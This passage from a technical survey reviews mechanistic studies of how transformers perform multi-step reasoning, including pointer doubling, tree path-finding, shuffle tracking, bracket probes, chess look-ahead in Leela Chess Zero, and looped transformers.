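Small transformers learned the task at the predicted depths. Two layers were enough for one hop, three for two hops, four for four hops and five for eight hops. Six layers handled 16 hops, the longest chain in the experiment. On one example, attention heads in layers 2 to 6 of the six-layer model matched jumps of 1, 1, 2, 3 and 8 hops, roughly doubling at each layer. A four-layer model that failed at 16 hops showed no clear pattern after its second layer. The evidence for these jumps comes only from attention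 patterns, so it doesn't establish that changing a jump would change the answer accordingly.

Written steps lengthen the chain less efficiently in this task, because a one-layer transformer needs at least k written tokens to make k hops, again unless it is very wide.

### What extra layers can buy

Merrill and Sabharwal use the same idea to decide whether a path connects two points in a network. If a path of up to four links leads from X to Y, and another leads from Y to Z, then a path of up to eight links leads from X to Z. Each round takes two layers and doubles the length of the paths the model has checked. Including some preparatory layers, the total for n points is 18 + 2 log₂ n layers, rounded up. So 32 layers are enough for any network of 128 points, and 80 are enough for about 2.1 billion.

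The construction saves layers by doing much more work in parallel. For n points, it needs n³ blank tokens in the prompt to test every possible halfway point at once, so a large model would run out of tokens long before it ran out of layers. It needs about 2.1 million tokens for 128 points and about 10²⁸ for 2.1 billion points.

These proofs show that suitable weights exist, but training might not find them. Merrill and Sabharwal therefore trained transformers to track rearrangements of five objects, which is much like the cup problem. They measured the longest sequence that each model could follow with at least 95 percent accuracy, using the best of several training runs. For models with 6 to 24 layers, the results fitted the line

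layers = 4.8 × log₂(length) − 15.8

Following a sequence of rearrangements twice as long took about five more layers. By this fit, 6 layers can follow about 23 rearrangements and 24 layers about 310. Doubling the model's width instead let it follow only about seven more.

Some tasks seem to require many steps in order, with no shortcut. One is calculating the output of an arbitrary logic circuit, in which each gate may depend on the gates before it. Unless a widely held conjecture is false, a network can't do this even if its number of layers grows with the logarithm of the input's length.

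### Finding a path in a tree

Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer Trained on a Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning Task*, found a network that carries out the steps of a task one layer at a time. They trained a six-layer transformer, with one attention head per layer, on trees of 16 nodes. Each prompt lists the tree's links in random order, then names a goal and the root. The goal is always at the tip of a branch, and the model has to write the path to it from the root. After training on 150,000 trees, the model wrote the complete path correctly for 99.7 percent of 15,000 new ones.

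Writing the first node after the root is hard because the model must already have worked out which branch leads to the goal. A search down from the root might have to try several branches, but a climb up from the goal never involves a choice, because every node has only one parent. The model learned to climb, so it writes the correct path but finds the nodes in reverse order. Its first layer attaches each node's parent to that node, and each later layer moves one link up. If the path is root, B, C, goal, the model finds C first, then B, and then writes B.

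To test this account, Brinkmann and colleagues replaced the output of each head with its output for a different tree that had the same node at the same height above the goal. If the head passes on only the identity of that node, the swap should not reduce performance. For paths of up to five links, the model kept close to 100 percent of its performance. This test is stricter than ordinary patching because it also checks that nothing else in the head's output matters.

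With six layers, the model can climb only five links. For longer paths, it also climbs from other nodes at the same time and stores these partial paths at tokens it no longer needs, such as commas. It then joins overlapping partial paths at the last position. When Brinkmann and colleagues replaced the stored paths with those from another tree, the predictions hardly changed for paths of up to five links but changed considerably for longer ones. The model also has a fallback, so no single sequence of steps explains all its answers. It favours the current node's children that have children of their own, which is a sensible guess when the goal is still far away.

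The detailed analysis covers only prompts that list the links from the leaves of the tree towards the root. *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* (2025) studies the same kind of task in a one-layer transformer that writes out its steps. To give the path from root to goal, the model must first write the path from goal to root and then reverse it, so its text would show the search in the order it happened.

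### Tracking a shuffled order

In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) trained Pythia and GPT-2 models on sequences of 100 shuffles of three or five objects, with the correct order after every shuffle as the target. They looked for evidence that the models worked out the order one shuffle at a time, as a person explaining the result normally would, and found none.

Many of the models instead seem to combine neighbouring shuffles, much as pointer doubling combines links. For example, starting from ABC, swapping the first two objects, then the last two, then the first two again and the last two again gives BAC, BCA, CBA and finally CAB. Each pair of swaps has the same effect as moving the first object to the end, and doing that twice also turns ABC into CAB. A network can work out the effect of the second pair without knowing the order the first pair produces.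 If each layer doubles the number of shuffles combined, the network could cover 100 shuffles in seven layers.

Li and colleagues tested this by changing the first shuffle in a sequence and then restoring the original states, at one layer, for all positions up to a chosen point. The stretch they had to restore grew roughly exponentially with depth, as expected if the distance that information about the first shuffle travels doubles with each layer. In a step-by-step method, that information would move one position further with each layer, so the stretch would lengthen steadily. The share of sequences whose final order could be read by probes also grew roughly exponentially with depth.

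Other models used a variant that first computed parity, meaning whether the total number of swaps was even or odd. This rules out half the possible orders, and the models then found the rest of the answer by combining shuffles. In these models, restoring only part of the sequence at the middle layers produced orders with the wrong parity, as expected if the model computes parity separately.

Both kinds of model were almost perfect on sequences up to about the length of those they were trained on, but accuracy fell steeply on longer ones. Models without the odd-or-even shortcut were generally more accurate on these longer sequences. Which method a model learned could depend only on the order of its training examples, so an account of the method that fits one model may be wrong for another with the same design and the same answers. Li and colleagues caution that their tests can rule methods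 out but can't prove that a model follows one exactly.

### A readable count of brackets

Closing nested brackets also seems to require keeping track of which brackets are open. In ([{}]), the nesting depth after each bracket is 1, 2, 3, 2, 1 and 0. If a probe could read these numbers from a model, a natural explanation would be that the model counts the depth and uses the count to decide which bracket to close.

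*Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (Sharma, Dawes and Raval, 2026) tested such an explanation in two-layer transformers. With 20 types of bracket, the models chose the right closing bracket at least 98 percent of the time, even when the matching opening bracket was ten or more positions back. A probe could partly read the nesting depth, and its readings had a correlation of 0.67 with the true values. But removing the direction the probe used did not reduce accuracy in any of four harder versions of the task.

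They got a similar result for the distance between two brackets in the nesting structure. Removing the two directions that best encoded it had no effect, while removing two random directions lowered accuracy by about 20 percentage points. The models clearly depended on a single attention connection from the closing position to the matching opening bracket. Blocking it cut accuracy by about 97 points, compared with 1.4 for a random connection.

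In a further test, Sharma and colleagues removed the directions that the probes had found only from the calculation of attention scores, and attention to the matching bracket fell by 78 to 89 percentage points. The information may help the model find the right bracket after all, although these tests removed between 8 and 32 of the state's 64 dimensions, which could do damage whatever those dimensions contain. The models may still use nesting structure, but the experiment shows that an explanation built from readouts would have centred on the count and missed the connection that the answer depends on.

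### Looking ahead in chess

Strong chess players often choose a move by working out what will follow. Leela Chess Zero, the strongest neural chess engine, normally combines a network with a separate program that searches possible continuations. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies the network alone. The network is a 15-layer transformer that treats the 64 squares like tokens and chooses a move in one pass.

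The study used 22,500 chess puzzles that the network solves and a weaker version does not. In one, White gives up a knight, Black's pawn has to take it, and White's rook then checkmates. If the network looks ahead, its choice of the knight move should depend on the rook move, the third move in the sequence.

Jenner and colleagues replaced the network's state at one square at a time with the state from a slightly altered board. At layer 10, replacing the state at the third move's target square had an average effect large enough to cut a 50 percent probability for the correct first move to 13 percent. Changing the most influential unrelated square had less than a third of this effect, measured in log odds. One attention head in layer 12 moves information from the third move's square to the first move's square. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, setting that connection to zero would cut a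 50 percent probability to 18 percent or less. Removing the head's other 4,095 connections together had a much smaller effect. A probe also identified the third move with 92 percent accuracy, compared with 15 percent in an untrained network.

The network therefore uses a future move to choose the present one, which is good evidence of composition. The human explanation fits the second move, Black's reply, less well. Changing that move's square had no comparable effect, perhaps because the reply is usually obvious in these puzzles. The results were also weaker when Black did not capture on the square where White had just moved, and the selection of puzzles made such captures unusually common.

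Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found signs of the fifth and seventh moves as well, although the seventh was barely detectable. The network also seems to evaluate more than one line of play. When Cruz altered the squares involved in one line, the network often switched to the first move of another. An account that traces only one sequence of moves would leave out this parallel computation.

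Successful look-ahead doesn't always decide the move. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, adapted the logit lens to the same network and found 8,648 difficult puzzles in which the winning move ranked first at an intermediate layer but not in the final output. Tests for look-ahead gave similar results on these puzzles and on solved ones, though the effects were somewhat smaller on the unsolved puzzles. In 63 percent of the unsolved puzzles, the winning move still ranked first just before the last feed-forward layer.

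Sandmann and colleagues attribute the change to a late-layer preference for safe moves, since many of the winning moves are sacrifices. Weakening one such preference at layer 13 recovered 71.7 percent of the lost solutions. But in a more general set of puzzles, weakening it also let the network solve about a third of those that no layer had solved before, so the intervention does more than restore lost answers. In any case, someone who understood only the look-ahead would predict moves that the network doesn't play.

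The lens readings don't look like steady refinement either. The network's playing strength rose only from 993 to 1,117 Elo points (the standard chess rating) between layers 5 and 11, then jumped to 2,268 by the end of the network. In the middle layers, the ranking of possible moves barely correlated with the final ranking.

### Running the same layers again

Looped transformers, which include GPT-6 Astra, run a block of layers several times, so they can take more sequential steps without more weights. Geiping and colleagues explored this design in 2025 to give models more computation on reasoning problems. Merrill and Sabharwal's method for finding connections in a graph also has this form. It repeats two layers, and each pass doubles the length of the paths it can find, so each pass is an identifiable step but does not correspond to following a single link.

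*Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) compared trained models that run the same layers one, two, four or eight times. Average benchmark scores rose with the number of passes, except at two of the model sizes. The extra passes may add new steps, or they may instead correct the same answer repeatedly.

Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, found that in many looped models the state after each layer approaches a fixed value as the loop repeats, and that this value differs from layer to layer. Suppose layer A halves the state and layer B adds 3. Starting from 0, the state after layer B is 3, then 4.5, then 5.25, and it approaches 6, while the state after layer A approaches 3. Once these values settle, every pass takes the state from 6 to 3 and back to 6, so each layer still changes the state but another pass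 contributes nothing new.

Blayney and colleagues also found that the repeated block tends to go through stages like those of an ordinary model, and repeats them on every pass. In such models, a pass is more like a full run of a shallower network than one step in a chain.

Settling doesn't rule out ordered steps, because a model that followed one link per pass would also stop changing once it reached the end of the chain. The two possibilities differ in settling time, since a model that follows links should need more passes for longer chains. Each intermediate item should also appear after its own pass, and replacing one should change the items that follow it.

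The looped model that Zhang, Wang and colleagues trained on two-hop questions represented a recalled bridge entity much as it represented an input word, which is some evidence that it used one pass per hop. But the model made exactly two passes, so this doesn't show how a model with many passes would divide up a longer chain.
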